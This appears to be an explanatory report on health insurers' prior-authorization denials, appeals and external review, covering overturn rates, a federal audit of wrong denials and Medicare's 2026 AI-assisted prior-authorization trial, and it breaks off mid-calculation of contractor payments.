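Published overturn rates can leave out most reversals because they count appeals but not calls. Suppose a plan denies 100 requests and reverses 24 of them after calls. Patients then appeal 8 of the remaining 76 denials, and the plan reverses 6. Its published overturn rate is 75 percent, based on those 8 appeals. But the plan has reversed 30 of its 100 denials, four-fifths of them after calls. *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials*, a report by the health department's inspector general (HHS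 OIG), urges the Medicare agency to collect data on individual requests, including the type of service and the contractor involved. If those data also covered calls, researchers could see how many denials are reversed before an appeal.

The reversals may also be missing from the data used to train the insurer's software. If the insurer trains its next model on initial decisions, Mrs Hall's case will count as a denial even if the medical director approved her stay after talking to her doctor.

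Training on final decisions would not necessarily solve this. Mrs Hall's case would now count as an approval, but her electronic summary might still contain the 150-foot figure, because the correction was made aloud. The model could then learn that patients who walk 150 feet need a nursing facility. To prevent this, someone would have to correct the figure and record that it came from a note written before the fall. But a medical director with another call waiting may write only "approved after discussion with physician".

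Fixed rules don't change in response to past cases. If calls keep reversing denials under the same rule, an employee has to notice the pattern and rewrite the rule. Until that happens, patients with the same problem will receive the same denial, and their doctors will have to make the same call. Insurers have the records to look for such patterns, but outsiders can't tell how often they do.

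## Formal appeals and independent review

If a peer-to-peer call fails or never happens, the patient can still appeal, normally to the insurer first and then to an external reviewer. The insurer has to accept the external reviewer's decision. Because of this order, the external reviewer mostly sees denials that the insurer has already upheld at least once.

### The levels of appeal

Employers' plans and the policies sold on the Affordable Care Act marketplaces follow similar rules. Medicare Advantage has its own.

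| | Employer and marketplace plans | Medicare Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Time to file an internal appeal | 180 days | 65 days |
| Insurer's deadline to decide it | 72 hours if urgent; otherwise 30 days before treatment, 60 days after | The same |
| Who decides it | Someone who did not make the first decision, advised by a qualified clinician | A physician with suitable expertise who did not make the first decision |
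| How external review starts | The patient asks for it within four months | The plan forwards the case automatically |
| External reviewer's deadline | 72 hours if urgent; otherwise 45 days | 72 hours if urgent; otherwise 30 days before treatment, 60 days after |
| Does the decision bind the insurer? | Yes | Yes |
| Where the patient can go next | Court | Administrative law judge, appeals council, federal court |

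Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Claims procedure*, an employer's plan can require at most two internal appeals before the patient may sue, and it can't charge for them. Marketplace plans have only one internal appeal. *Independent Review Organization and Proton Therapy* suggests finding out how often second appeals succeed before deciding whether to go straight to external review.

An employer plan must give the specific reason for a denial in its letter and list any missing material. If the plan relied on an internal guideline, it must include the guideline in the letter or offer a free copy. A patient can therefore find out which criterion she failed. But the rule doesn't mention predictive scores, and an insurer could argue that a low score only selected her request for review.

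Patients can add evidence that the first reviewer did not have, such as a doctor's letter or a new scan. In private coverage, the external reviewer decides the case afresh. According to *Health Care Reform*, a guide from the law firm Reinhart, the reviewer considers the medical records, the treating doctor's recommendation, practice guidelines, and the plan's terms and clinical criteria. In Medicare Advantage, the external reviewer applies Medicare's coverage rules.

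When a Medicare Advantage plan stops paying for a nursing-facility stay that has already begun, the patient can appeal directly to an outside contractor, called a Quality Improvement Organization, if she files by noon on the day before coverage ends. Mrs Hall's plan refused to cover her admission, so she has to appeal to the plan first. The internal and external decisions can together take six days if the plan treats her appeal as urgent. Otherwise they can take 60 days, which is longer than the three-week stay her doctor ordered.

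### Denials that do not qualify

*External Review*, the federal government's guide for patients with private coverage, says outside reviewers can consider denials involving medical judgment, denials of treatment as experimental, and some cancellations of coverage. A denial over a missing form may not qualify for external review.

The wording of a denial letter can therefore affect whether a patient gets an external review. Cigna called Nick van Terheyden's vitamin D test medically unnecessary, which helped him reach the external reviewer who reversed the denial. If Cigna had called the problem a coding mismatch, it could have argued that the denial involved no medical judgment.

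Insurers seldom give medical necessity as the reason for refusing a claim. KFF's *Claims Denials and Appeals in ACA Marketplace Plans in 2024* attributes 5 percent of in-network denials to medical necessity, 25 percent to administrative reasons and 36 percent to "other" reasons. Some of those other denials may also have involved medical judgment. But under federal rules, the plan decides whether a dispute is eligible for external review, and a patient who disagrees has little recourse, according to KFF's *Consumer Appeal Rights in Private Health Coverage*.

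External review can also become unavailable. Some insurers in Alabama, Florida, Georgia, Texas and Wisconsin use a process run by the federal health department. It closed on 1 July 2026, according to CMS's *Affordable Care Act*, and reopened on 31 July. CMS's *HHS-administered Federal External Review Process Deadline Extension* (2026) gave patients whose deadlines fell during the closure until 2 October to file. The extension preserved their right to a review, but it did not help patients who needed a decision within 72 hours during the closure.

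### What an outside reviewer can correct

The physician who decides an internal appeal usually applies the same criteria as the first physician. How often appeals succeed seems to depend on the insurer. RAND's *Inside the Black Box of Managed Care Decisions* describes early research on two large California insurers. When patients appealed denials of future care, one insurer reversed about a third of them and the other about two-thirds. The second insurer may have made more mistakes at first or been more willing to admit them.

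An external reviewer can question the insurer's criteria. If Mrs Hall's plan had refused her stay under a 50-foot walking limit stricter than Medicare's rules, the plan's physicians would probably have applied the same limit on appeal. The external reviewer has to apply Medicare's rules and could have approved the stay.

Specialist knowledge should matter less, because insurers' reviewers are also supposed to be qualified. In California, only a licensed professional competent in the clinical issues may deny care as medically unnecessary, according to the California Health Care Foundation (2017). Patients don't always trust that this will happen. HEALTH CARE un-covered's *When Insurance Says No, Some Patients Are Going Straight to the Top* describes an eleven-page appeal that Donald Grant, a Californian with a damaged spinal cord, sent to UnitedHealth Group in September 2026 to get an out-of-network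 surgeon covered. He demanded that a named specialist with no connection to the original denial review the case, and he cited the federal regulation behind his demand.

The external reviewer may also have a more complete file, because someone has often found out what was missing by then. Elisabeth Benjamin, a patient advocate in New York, told ProPublica that her organisation writes appeals for people, "sometimes going through thousands of pages of medical records". *This Little-Known Appeal Could Force Your Insurer to Pay for Lifesaving Care* (Eldeib, 2025) also describes the case of Teressa Sutton-Schulman, whose husband's treatment had cost the couple more than $70,000. The insurer refused to pay, and an outside physician, Neal Goldenberg, helped overturn the denial.

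Mrs Hall's external reviewer would receive the same 60 pages as the plan's physicians, along with their denials. If her doctor's appeal letter pointed out that the note about walking 150 feet was written before her fall, the reviewer would be unlikely to overlook this. If the letter said only that she needed rehabilitation, a hurried reviewer could make the same mistake as the medical director.

The reviewer's independence also has limits. Under state laws, a state agency usually hires the review organisations, but in much of the federal system the health plans hire them, according to KFF. An organisation that relies on insurers for contracts has some reason not to annoy them. To reduce this risk, the rules require plans to assign cases at random or in some other impartial way, according to Reinhart. It is hard to tell how well this works, because the best statistics come from states that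 run their own systems. Employers that fund their own plans generally use the federal process, so their workers may fare better or worse than those statistics suggest.

### How often outside reviewers reverse denials

The broadest recent study appeared in the journal *Health Affairs* in December 2025. Grace Lin and colleagues at the University of California, San Francisco collected 51,236 external review decisions made between 2019 and 2023 in California, New York, Washington and Oregon. Reviewers overturned 46 percent of the denials, according to the Becker's article *Health plans losing nearly half of cases that reach independent medical review*.

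Results differed widely between the states. California's reviewers overturned most of the denials they considered, while Washington's upheld more than two-thirds. The two states may differ in their insurers, types of dispute or reviewers. New York supplied 33,259 of the cases, or 65 percent, so the overall figure mostly reflects New York's results.

UCSF's *Insurance Appeals* reports that reviewers overturned nearly a third of 941 denials of genetic tests for cancer. The overturn rate was 7.3 percent for melanoma and 54.8 percent for ovarian cancer. Lin and colleagues suggest that a high rate may mean insurers' policies have fallen behind the medical evidence. In that case, updating the policies would help more patients than having insurers' physicians read each file more carefully.

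In a research letter published in JAMA Internal Medicine in April 2026, Ayesha Rahim, Joseph Dov Bruch and colleagues studied 51,394 cases, all from New York, closed between 31 May 2019 and 10 December 2025. MHANYS's *Huge Rates of Insurance Denials Get Overturned by Independent Review Experts* (2026), which reproduces a MedPage Today article, gives an overall overturn rate of 46.7 percent, with an increase from 38 percent in 2019 to 52.5 percent in 2025.

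| New York cases | Share overturned |
|---|---|
| Home health care | 78.4% |
| Treatment for substance abuse | 61.5% |
| Mental health services | 60.6% |
| Nervous-system and neuromuscular disorders | 53.1% |
| Cancer | 45.1% |
| All cases | 46.7% |

Home care makes up about 13 percent of the cases but 21 percent of the reversals. Without it, the overall reversal rate would be about 42 percent. The mix of services also makes insurers harder to compare. Their reversal rates ranged from about 36 percent at MetroPlus Health Plan to 85 percent at Centers Plan for Healthy Living, according to Healthcare Dive. Centers Plan specialises in long-term care, so disputes over home care may explain much of its high rate. Rates at the large for-profit insurers were roughly 40 to 50 percent.

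The two studies overlap heavily, so they shouldn't count as separate confirmation. Most of Lin's New York cases fall within the period that Rahim and colleagues studied. The totals add up to 102,630 cases, but the number of different cases is probably closer to 70,000.

Reviewers sided with the patient in 259 of 517 cases in the first year of Pennsylvania's external review programme, WHYY reported.

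### Whether AI explains the rise in New York

Neither study identifies which denials involved software, so neither can show that automated denials were overturned more often than others. Nor can they link the rise in New York's overturn rate to insurers' growing use of software over the same period.

Outside reviewers were overturning a similar share of denials long before insurers used today's AI tools. A study of programmes in 41 states and Washington, D.C., found that reviewers overturned an average of 45 percent of denials in the early 2000s, according to KFF Health News' *States’ Programs To Resolve Disputes Between Patients and Health Plans Infrequently Used*. New York's rate was about 45 percent in Insurance Journal's *N.Y. Report* (2006), and California's was 43 percent from 2001 to 2013, according to California Healthline's *DOI Analysis*. New York's 38 percent in 2019 was therefore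 a low starting point, and the increase since then looks less dramatic compared with the 2006 figure.

A change in the mix of cases could raise the overturn rate even if insurers judged every type of case as well as before. If reviewers kept overturning 78 percent of home care denials and 42 percent of the rest while home care grew from 5 to 25 percent of cases, the overall rate would rise from about 44 to 51 percent.

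Patients may also have become better at appealing, partly by using AI themselves. The Los Angeles Times' *Patients who fight health insurance denials often win* (2026) describes Amy Smith, a Kentucky teacher with a rare bile duct cancer. Blue Cross Blue Shield of Texas repeatedly refused to cover a liver transplant, which she called her only chance of a cure. She eventually won approval with help from Claimable, a company that uses AI to help write appeal letters, and received the new liver in May. Claimable also helped with Grant's appeal to UnitedHealth. If letters like these became common, the overturn rate could rise without an increase in wrong denials.

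Insurers can also influence the rate by reversing denials before the reviewer decides. InsuranceNewsNet's *60-80% of Insurance Denials Overturned or Reversed* reports a campaign group's figures for California in 2016, in which reversals by reviewers and by insurers themselves together account for 60 percent of medical necessity cases. An insurer that concedes its weakest cases leaves the reviewer with stronger ones, so the overturn rate falls even though more patients get their care.

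The number of cases in New York may have grown less than it appears to have. The count rose from 4,128 in 2019 to 9,805 in 2025, but the data begin on 31 May 2019. If the 2019 figure covers only seven months, a full year would have had about 7,000 cases, and the annual number grew by about 40% instead of more than doubling.

Rahim told MedPage Today that without a comparison group, the researchers could not distinguish between the possible explanations. To test the effect of AI, they would need to know how each denial was made and compare automated denials with other denials from the same insurer for the same service.

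### Medicare cases that patients usually lose

Outside reviewers overturn nearly half of denials in some settings but fewer in others. *Can I Stay, or Must I Go Now?* examined appeals by patients at one skilled nursing facility who wanted to stay past their discharge date. Of 453 admissions between March 2024 and March 2025, 47 led to an appeal, and 11 of those patients won. Twenty-seven of the 47 were in Medicare Advantage and the rest were in traditional Medicare, so the results don't describe insurers alone.

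Even a successful appeal gained little time. Patients who won left a median of eight days after first appealing, compared with four days for those who lost. Four extra days of therapy might be valuable to a patient like Mrs Hall, but they wouldn't replace the weeks her doctor had ordered.

Reversals are also rare in Medicare's drug benefit. *Reasons for and Outcomes of Medicare Part D Appeals* found that patients seldom won disputes over GLP-1 drugs, which treat diabetes and obesity, at independent review between 2020 and 2025. By 2025, about half of the unfavourable decisions were due to off-label prescribing (for a use that regulators have not approved). *Trends in Formulary Coverage of Nonprotected Class Drugs Granted FDA Accelerated Approval* reports that 139 of 151 appeals for an inhaled antibiotic failed, 93 of them because the use was off-label or not medically accepted.

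Medicare's drug benefit generally excludes such uses, so a reviewer can't order coverage just because the drug might help. These low rates may therefore mean that most of the denials followed the rules, so they are weak evidence that the reviewers were biased towards the plans.

### Whether the outside reviewers are right

Rahim and colleagues assumed each reversal was correct and the denial wrong, according to ACDIS's *Insurance denials overturned at high rates by independent review experts, analysis says*. Bruch acknowledged that the outside reviewer may have received more information than the insurer. The reviewer may also be mistaken.

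*A Critical Examination of Independent Medical Review Decision-making for Cardiovascular Procedures* (2023) suggests that independent reviewers can also make wrong decisions. It examined 159 California reviews of heart and blood-vessel procedures from 2015 to 2020, in which reviewers overturned 52 percent of the denials. State rules require reviewers to cite specific medical evidence, but fewer than a quarter of the reviews cited any. Slightly more than a third of the decisions conflicted with professional guidelines or published research, mainly because reviewers recommended invasive procedures before patients had tried medicines or less invasive treatments.

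That comes to more than 50 questionable decisions, many of them apparently in the patient's favour. The insurers lost only about 83 cases in total, so they may have been right by the guidelines in a substantial share of those losses. But guidelines describe the usual patient, and some of these patients may have had good reasons to skip a step. Their plans' coverage rules may also have been less strict than the guidelines.

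Similarly, in a study of urology appeals in New York, cases with a reference to the American Urological Association's guidelines had about 70 percent lower odds of reversal, AUANews reports. Reviewers who consult guidelines may agree with insurers more often, or they may cite guidelines mostly when they need to justify a refusal.

Outside reviewers may disagree with one another about the same file, as Humana's own reviewers did over a sample request. The California Legislature (1999) created an independent review system that opened in 2001. Under its rules, the patient gets the service if the reviewers split evenly.

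No published study appears to have measured how often external reviewers agree with one another. Agreement can't be inferred from overturn rates, because two reviewers who each overturned 46 percent of denials at random would still agree on about half of all files. In New York, reviewers overturned 78 percent of denials for home care and 45 percent for cancer. Chance could hardly produce such a large difference, which suggests that decisions are far from random. But reviewers could follow these broad patterns and still disagree often about individual patients.

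States could cheaply measure how often review organisations disagree. New York has three certified organisations, and it could send a sample of one organisation's closed cases to another without revealing the first decision. If the second organisation often reached the opposite result, the outcome for a patient like Mrs Hall would depend heavily on which organisation received her file.

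## What overturn rates say about wrong denials

Medicare Advantage insurers reverse most of the denials that patients appeal. This overturn rate covers only contested denials, so it is not enough to support the conclusion, common among critics, that most denials are wrong. The more useful number is the correction rate, the share of all wrong denials that an insurer or reviewer reverses at any stage. Nobody can calculate it without knowing how many uncontested denials were wrong.

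### Medicare Advantage in 2024

According to KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), insurers denied 4.1 million requests in full or in part in 2024. Patients and doctors appealed 11.5 percent of those denials, and insurers overturned 80.7 percent of the appealed denials. Appeals therefore reversed about 9.3 percent of all denials, while 88.5 percent went unappealed.

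If every appeal decision was right, 93 of the 1,000 denials were wrong and 22 were right. The other 885 had no appeal decision and could have been either. The share of denials that were wrong could therefore be anywhere from 9.3 percent, if all 885 were right, to 97.8 percent, if all 885 were wrong. Neither extreme is plausible, but the appeal data can't narrow the range.

Appeal decisions can also be wrong, and an insurer may have reasons to reverse a denial it still considers correct. A loss at external review hurts a plan's star rating, the quality score that Medicare publishes. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post Acute Care* (2026) suggests that insurers who expect few appeals may prefer to give in when one is filed.

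KFF also mentions missing documents, but a denial reversed for that reason was still wrong if the patient met the coverage rules all along. The star-rating explanation is a stronger reason to doubt the overturn rate as a measure of error, because it implies that some of the reversed denials were right.

### Who appeals

Appealed denials aren't a random sample, so their overturn rate may not be a fair estimate for all denials. Doctors are more likely to appeal when the case looks strong, so uncontested denials are probably right more often than appealed ones. But some patients with strong cases are in no condition to appeal. Miranda Yaver, a health policy researcher at the University of Pittsburgh, makes this point about older people with cognitive decline in Connole (2026), *OIG MA Report Draws Health Plan Ire, but Expert Wants Transparency*. Others don't know their rights. In a 2023 KFF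 survey, only 58 percent of people with Medicare knew that they could take a denial to an outside reviewer.

There is some evidence that patients pass up appeals they could win. The appeal rate in Medicare Advantage rose from 7.5 percent in 2019 to 11.5 percent in 2024, and insurers overturned more than 80 percent of appealed denials every year. If patients had appealed only the strongest cases in 2019, the additional appeals should have lowered the success rate. However, the mix of services may have changed, and the success rate would also have stayed high if insurers gave in to almost everyone who appealed.

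The table uses KFF's figures to compare several kinds of denial. The last two columns are calculated from the first two, on the assumption that appeal decisions are right.

| Denials | Appeal rate | Overturn rate | Share of all denials reversed on appeal | Highest possible share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare Advantage, all services, 2024 | 11.5% | 80.7% | 9.3% | 97.8% |
| Medicare Advantage, skilled nursing facilities, June 2024 | 18% | 95% | 17% | 99% |
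| Medicare Advantage, inpatient rehabilitation, June 2024 | 31% | 43% | 13% | 82% |
| Medicare Advantage, long-term care hospitals, June 2024 | 36% | 36% | 13% | 77% |
| Traditional Medicare, selected services, 2022 | 6.4% | 28.7% | 1.8% | 95% |
| Marketplace plans, in-network claims, 2024 | 0.3% | 34% | 0.1% | 99.8% |

The overturn rate for nursing-facility denials is more than two and a half times the rate for long-term care hospitals. But patients appealed nursing-facility denials half as often, so the shares of all denials reversed are much closer, at 17 percent for nursing facilities and 13 percent for long-term care hospitals.

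In traditional Medicare, a service with a higher overturn rate on appeal can have a smaller share of its total denials reversed. Appeals over medical equipment succeeded 63.9 percent of the time in 2022, compared with 26.3 percent for non-emergency ambulance transport. But people appealed only 1.5 percent of equipment denials, compared with 19.6 percent of ambulance denials, so appeals reversed about 1 percent of all equipment denials and 5 percent of all ambulance denials.

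Traditional Medicare's lower overturn rate does not show that its first decisions are more accurate than insurers'. Its first reviewers might be better, but its appeal reviewers might instead be stricter, or its patients might appeal weaker cases. It also requires prior authorization for only a few services, some of which, such as eyelid surgery, are often cosmetic.

The marketplace figures are the least comparable because they concern bills for care already given. KFF counted about 85 million denied in-network claims in 2024 and at least 262,982 appeals. Some of the denied claims were eventually paid after a doctor's office filed a new claim, but the original claims still count as denials. The appeal statistics don't include these corrections.

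Marketplace overturn rates are also unstable. Insurers overturned 44 percent of appealed denials in 2023 and 34 percent in 2024. In California's marketplace, insurers overturned about 60 percent in 2023, but Lo, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Claims Denials and Appeals in ACA Marketplace Plans in 2023*, found that excluding one unusual insurer lowered the rate to 39 percent.

### The alleged 90 percent error rate

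The plaintiffs suing UnitedHealth allege that nH Predict has a 90 percent error rate. In June 2024, insurers overturned 97 percent of the appealed nursing-facility denials that naviHealth had issued for them, according to HHS OIG. If the plaintiffs' figure is also a share of appealed denials, it isn't an error rate, because it leaves out the denials that no one appealed.

The naviHealth figures show how large the difference can be. The company denied 14 percent of requests for nursing-facility admission, or 140 out of every 1,000. If patients appealed 18 percent of those denials, the average for all the insurers studied, they would appeal about 25 and insurers would reverse about 24. Those reversals would be 97 percent of the appeals, 17 percent of the denials and 2.4 percent of all decisions.

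If every uncontested denial was wrong too, naviHealth wrongly refused 139 of the 1,000 requests, or 99 percent of its denials and about 14 percent of its decisions. Readers therefore can't interpret a claim about a "90 percent error rate" without knowing its denominator.

A wrong denial is also different from a wrong prediction. Testing nH Predict's accuracy would require comparing its estimated lengths of stay with the time patients turned out to need. The Medicare Rights Center links the 97 percent figure to reporting on naviHealth's use of AI. But UnitedHealth says coordinators had stopped using nH Predict for prior authorization a year earlier. If that is right, these reversals are poor evidence about the program.

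The high overturn rate still reflects badly on the process. UnitedHealth overturned 99.7 percent of its appealed nursing-facility denials, according to the Becker's article *Feds shed light on Medicare Advantage post-acute care denials*. Either its first decisions were wrong in nearly every appealed case, or the company reversed them without judging each case closely. If it did the latter, a reversal is weak evidence that the original denial was wrong.

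### An audit of denials, appealed or not

The leading estimate of how many denials are wrong comes from the HHS Office of Inspector General's *Some Medicare Advantage Organization Denials of Prior Authorization Requests Raise Concerns* (2022). The office randomly sampled 250 prior authorization denials issued in the first week of June 2019 by 15 of the largest insurers, which covered nearly 80 percent of Medicare Advantage members, and excluded three denials as ineligible.

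Experts in medical coding checked the other 247 against the coverage rules. If a case depended on medical necessity, a physician chosen for the type of service read the records. A physician who thought the care was necessary, or was unsure, discussed the case with a panel of three. The investigators counted the care as necessary only if the panel reached a consensus.

They estimated that 13.3 percent of the denials (95 percent confidence interval, 8.9 to 19.3 percent) were for care that met Medicare's coverage rules, or 1,631 wrong denials in one week. An earlier report from the same office found that insurers overturned about 75 percent of appealed denials between 2014 and 2016. The years differ and the earlier figure includes payment disputes, but using it as an error rate would probably have greatly overstated the share of denials that were wrong.

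The 13 percent may be too low. The auditors needed a panel to find a denial wrong but only one physician to confirm it. They also relied on records that the insurers supplied. If Mrs Hall's file had not mentioned that she lived alone on the third floor, they could have confirmed a denial that was wrong on the facts. The figure may also be too high, because the auditors used clinical judgment and another panel might have sided with the insurers in some close cases.

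Many of the wrong denials came from criteria that Medicare's rules did not contain. One insurer refused a walker to a 76-year-old with post-polio syndrome because the patient had received a cane within the past five years. The insurer allowed only one such device in that period, but Medicare's rule had no such limit, and the panel concluded that the patient couldn't walk safely with a cane alone. A reviewer who read the file correctly could still have denied the request by applying the insurer's limit.

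Other insurers asked for documents they didn't need or already had. One denied a bladder injection for lack of information about the patient's earlier treatment, although those records were in the file. A careful reader could have caught that mistake. The auditors attributed some denials to more than one cause, and the sample was too small for them to estimate how common each cause was.

AHIP replied that the auditors had objected to just 33 of the 247 denials and that insurers approved 95 percent of requests in 2018, according to ThinkAdvisor's *Medicare Advantage Plans Hit Back at Report on Coverage Denials* (2022). Neither point contradicts the finding, because 33 of 247 is 13 percent and a high approval rate doesn't show that the denials were correct.

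AHIP's stronger argument was that many of the disputed cases reflected unclear government guidance. The HHS Office of Inspector General partly agreed. Medicare officials had told its investigators that plans could add evidence-based criteria that didn't contradict Medicare's rules, so the investigators couldn't determine whether all of these denials were forbidden. But the patients would probably have received the care in traditional Medicare, and unclear guidance doesn't explain why an insurer would ask for records it already had.

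A federal rule has since clarified that, for coverage from 2024 onwards, Medicare Advantage plans can't be more restrictive than traditional Medicare, which may have reduced one kind of wrong denial. Insurers have also changed their software since 2019, and they denied 7.7 percent of requests in 2024, up from 5 percent in 2018. If 13.3 percent of the 2024 denials were wrong, about 545,000 requests were wrongly denied, but there is no recent audit to show whether that percentage still holds.

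### How many of the wrong denials were corrected

The 2022 audit also provides a rare direct measure of how often wrong denials are corrected. Of the estimated 1,631 wrong denials, insurers reversed 343, or about 21 percent, within three months. Most of those reversals followed an appeal. The estimate is imprecise because it is based on few cases.

Every decided appeal of a wrong denial in the sample succeeded, so the overturn rate for these patients was 100 percent. The correction rate was about 21 percent because most of the patients either didn't appeal or were still waiting for a decision when the auditors collected the files.

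The same data give a reason to doubt that reversals always expose errors. KFF's figures for 2019 imply that appeals reversed at least 6 percent of all denials, but in the audit only 2.8 percent of denials were both wrong and reversed. Some reversals probably came after the auditors' three-month cutoff, and the confidence interval runs up to 5.7 percent. But insurers may also have reversed many denials that the auditors would have considered right, perhaps because the patient's condition had changed or because they wanted to avoid a dispute.

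The investigators also examined 183 refusals to pay for care already provided. They estimated that 18.1 percent of such refusals were wrong, mostly because of staff mistakes or badly programmed software. Insurers reversed about 35 percent of the wrong refusals within three months. One insurer's system was supposed to send certain bills to a person but didn't, so no clinician could have caught errors in them. The insurer found that the same fault might have affected 163 other payment requests.

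### The 2026 reports on care after a hospital stay

In June 2026, the inspector general published two reports on nursing facilities, rehabilitation facilities and long-term care hospitals. They cover June 2024 and 19 insurers with 29.3 million members, about 86 percent of Medicare Advantage enrolment, according to PALTmed. They contain far more data than the 2022 audit, but the data are counts of requests, denials and appeals. The investigators did not judge individual files, so the reports can't replace the audit's estimate of 13 percent.

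According to TechTarget's *Top Medicare Advantage plans deny up to 80% of rehab requests*, the inspector general's office acknowledged that it could not tell from the data whether the denials were appropriate, and it plans to review a sample of case files. Others have been less cautious. In *New OIG Findings Underscore Barriers to SNF Care in Medicare Advantage*, LeadingAge, an association of non-profit care providers, treats the high success rates of appeals as a sign that initial decisions "were often wrong". Henry, in *OIG reports blast prior authorization use in Medicare Advantage*, concludes that many patients who didn't appeal would probably have received care if they had.

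Henry's conclusion may be right, but that depends on how similar the unappealed cases were to the appealed ones. Insurers denied about 10,500 requests for rehabilitation facilities and 2,100 for long-term care hospitals that month. Patients did not appeal about 7,200 and 1,300 of these denials, respectively. If those patients had appealed and won as often as the ones who did appeal, about 3,600 more would have received approval. If they had won half as often, about 1,800 more would have. Even the lower number is large for a single month, though some of those approvals might have been for care that didn't meet the rules.

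The differences between insurers are also hard to interpret. Overturn rates for rehabilitation denials ranged from 14 to 86 percent, according to HHS Office of Inspector General's *The Three Largest Medicare Advantage Organizations Denied Requests for Long-Term Acute Care*. Only a review of the case files could show whether an insurer with a 14 percent rate makes accurate initial decisions or upholds wrong ones.

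According to the Becker's article *Health plans challenge OIG's MA post-acute findings*, AHIP objected that the reports did not separate clinical denials from administrative ones, such as denials for missing documents or out-of-network care. The objection is fair, because without that breakdown the 95 percent overturn rate for nursing facilities can't show how often medical directors misjudge a patient's needs.

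AHIP also cited a 2018 audit in which the inspector general estimated that traditional Medicare had paid rehabilitation facilities $5.7 billion for care that wasn't reasonable and necessary. Insurers can wrongly approve care too, and appeals never expose those mistakes because no patient contests an approval. But the audit doesn't show that the requests these insurers denied were unnecessary.

Yaver suggested requiring insurers to explain each reversal, which would help separate an early mistake from a billing error or a change in the patient's condition. The Medicare agency neither accepted nor rejected the inspector general's recommendation to collect data on each request. It is already testing more detailed reporting by service and plan, and expects to require it from all plans in 2027. These data would show where denials are concentrated, but not how many were wrong without an audit of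 the files.

A recent review by UnitedHealth doesn't fill the gap either. It found minor problems in how UnitedHealthcare writes its medical policies but did not evaluate how staff apply them, according to Parduhn (2026), in *UnitedHealth audit of insurer policies ducks question of denials*.

### A worked example

In a hypothetical example, software recommends denying 100 requests that all meet the coverage rules. The first clinician to review them catches 30 of the errors, so the insurer issues 70 wrong denials. Doctors request peer-to-peer calls for 14 of these (20 percent), and the insurer reverses about 10 of the 14 (70 percent) after the calls, which leaves about 60 wrong denials in place.

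At KFF's 2024 rates, patients would appeal 11.5 percent of the remaining denials, or about 7, and the insurer would reverse 80.7 percent of those, or between 5 and 6. In total, the process would correct about 45 of the 100 mistakes and leave 55 in place.

Only the two appeal rates come from real data, and they describe all denials, including correct ones. Patients may appeal wrong denials more often. The correction rate is 22 percent among the 70 denials that the insurer issued. This is close to the 21 percent from the 2022 audit, but the agreement is partly luck because the other rates are invented.

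The next table changes one rate at a time.

| Change | Mistakes corrected out of 100 |
|---|---|
| None | 45.4 |
| Every appeal succeeds | 46.7 |
| Patients appeal twice as often | 51.0 |
| First review catches 40 mistakes instead of 30 | 53.2 |
| Doctors request calls twice as often | 54.3 |

Making every appeal succeed would correct only about one more mistake, because few patients appeal and most who do already win. Doubling the appeal rate would correct between five and six more. At an overturn rate of 80.7 percent, each additional appeal corrects 0.807 of a mistake on average, while guaranteeing the success of an existing appeal adds only 0.193, so doubling the number of appeals would correct about four times as many mistakes.

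This assumes the new appeals would succeed as often as existing ones. They might not, since people who need encouragement to appeal may have less help with the paperwork. But if only about one in five new appeals succeeded, the gain would still match that from making every existing appeal succeed.

The result would be different if appeal reviewers overturned fewer than half of the wrong denials that reached them. If they overturned only 30 percent, for example, making all their decisions correct would reverse more wrong denials than doubling the number of appeals. The overturn rate for long-term care hospitals is 36 percent, but that figure includes appeals against correct denials, so it doesn't show whether reviewers overturn more or less than half of the wrong ones.

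Catching ten more mistakes at the first review raises the total number corrected by only about eight, because calls and appeals would have corrected the other two. Those two patients still benefit, since they get their care without a dispute. KFF puts the average delay after an initial denial at five to six days for the services in the 2026 reports.

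## Medicare's 2026 trial of AI-assisted prior authorization

The last example used invented rates because insurers don't publish real ones, but a federal trial could supply similar figures for traditional Medicare. Since January 2026, six technology companies have used AI to review requests for a short list of services under the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) model, and a clinician must confirm every refusal. The Medicare agency has published little about how well this works. Much of the evidence comes from records that the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, obtained by suing the agency, as Cohen (2026) describes in *New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare’s AI Prior Authorization Experiment*.

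### From the request to the appeal

The trial covers Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington and runs through 2031, according to CMS's *WISeR Participant Guide* (2026). It began with 13 services, including epidural steroid injections for pain, implanted nerve stimulators, knee arthroscopy for osteoarthritis and, in some of the states, skin substitutes for chronic wounds. It excludes emergency care and Medicare Advantage, so it would not apply to Mrs Hall. Suppose her neighbour, Mr Reed, has traditional Medicare and pain running down one leg, and his doctor wants to give him an epidural injection.

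The doctor can ask for approval before giving Mr Reed the injection. The company assigned to her state should normally answer within three days, or two if waiting could endanger his life or health. She can also give the injection without asking, but Medicare then withholds payment while the company reviews the records, and she may not be paid. She has 45 days to send the records.

If the company finds that the injection doesn't meet Medicare's coverage rules, it issues a non-affirmation, the trial's term for a refusal before treatment. One of its clinicians must first medically review the request and confirm the finding. The guide sets no minimum time for this review, which leaves much the same gap as the insurers' 2025 pledge. A company can also dismiss a request without anyone considering medical necessity, for example because the patient's Medicare number is invalid.

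After a non-affirmation, Mr Reed's doctor can resubmit the request as often as she likes and ask for a peer-to-peer call each time. On paper, these calls are better than many in Medicare Advantage. The company must provide a clinician with expertise in the condition, and the call must lead to a decision within 24 hours. The AMA has asked insurers for almost the same terms since 2021. The clinician must also give priority to Medicare's published coverage rules, which leaves the company less room to apply stricter criteria.

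Mr Reed's right to a formal appeal is weaker than Mrs Hall's. She can appeal before she receives care, but he can't appeal a non-affirmation. His doctor would have to give the injection anyway, send the bill, wait for Medicare to deny it and appeal that denial. CMS's *WISeR Model Frequently Asked Questions* says the doctor must warn him in writing before the injection that Medicare may not pay. If he can't risk paying the bill himself, he will probably go without the injection, and his case won't appear in the appeal statistics.

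### What a company earns from a refusal

Medicare pays its ordinary claims contractors for the cost of their reviews, but the WISeR companies earn money only from requests and claims they refuse. For each non-affirmation that stands, Medicare takes the average amount it has recently paid for the service in that area and reduces it by the share of such claims that its contractors were already denying as medically unnecessary in 2025. The company receives 25 percent of the remainder, multiplied by 100, 95 or 90 percent depending on its quality score.

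Suppose that Medicare pays an average of $8,000 for an implanted device, that contractors were already denying 5 percent of claims for it, and that the company has a high quality score:

$8,000 × 0.95 × 0.25 × 1.00 = $1,900

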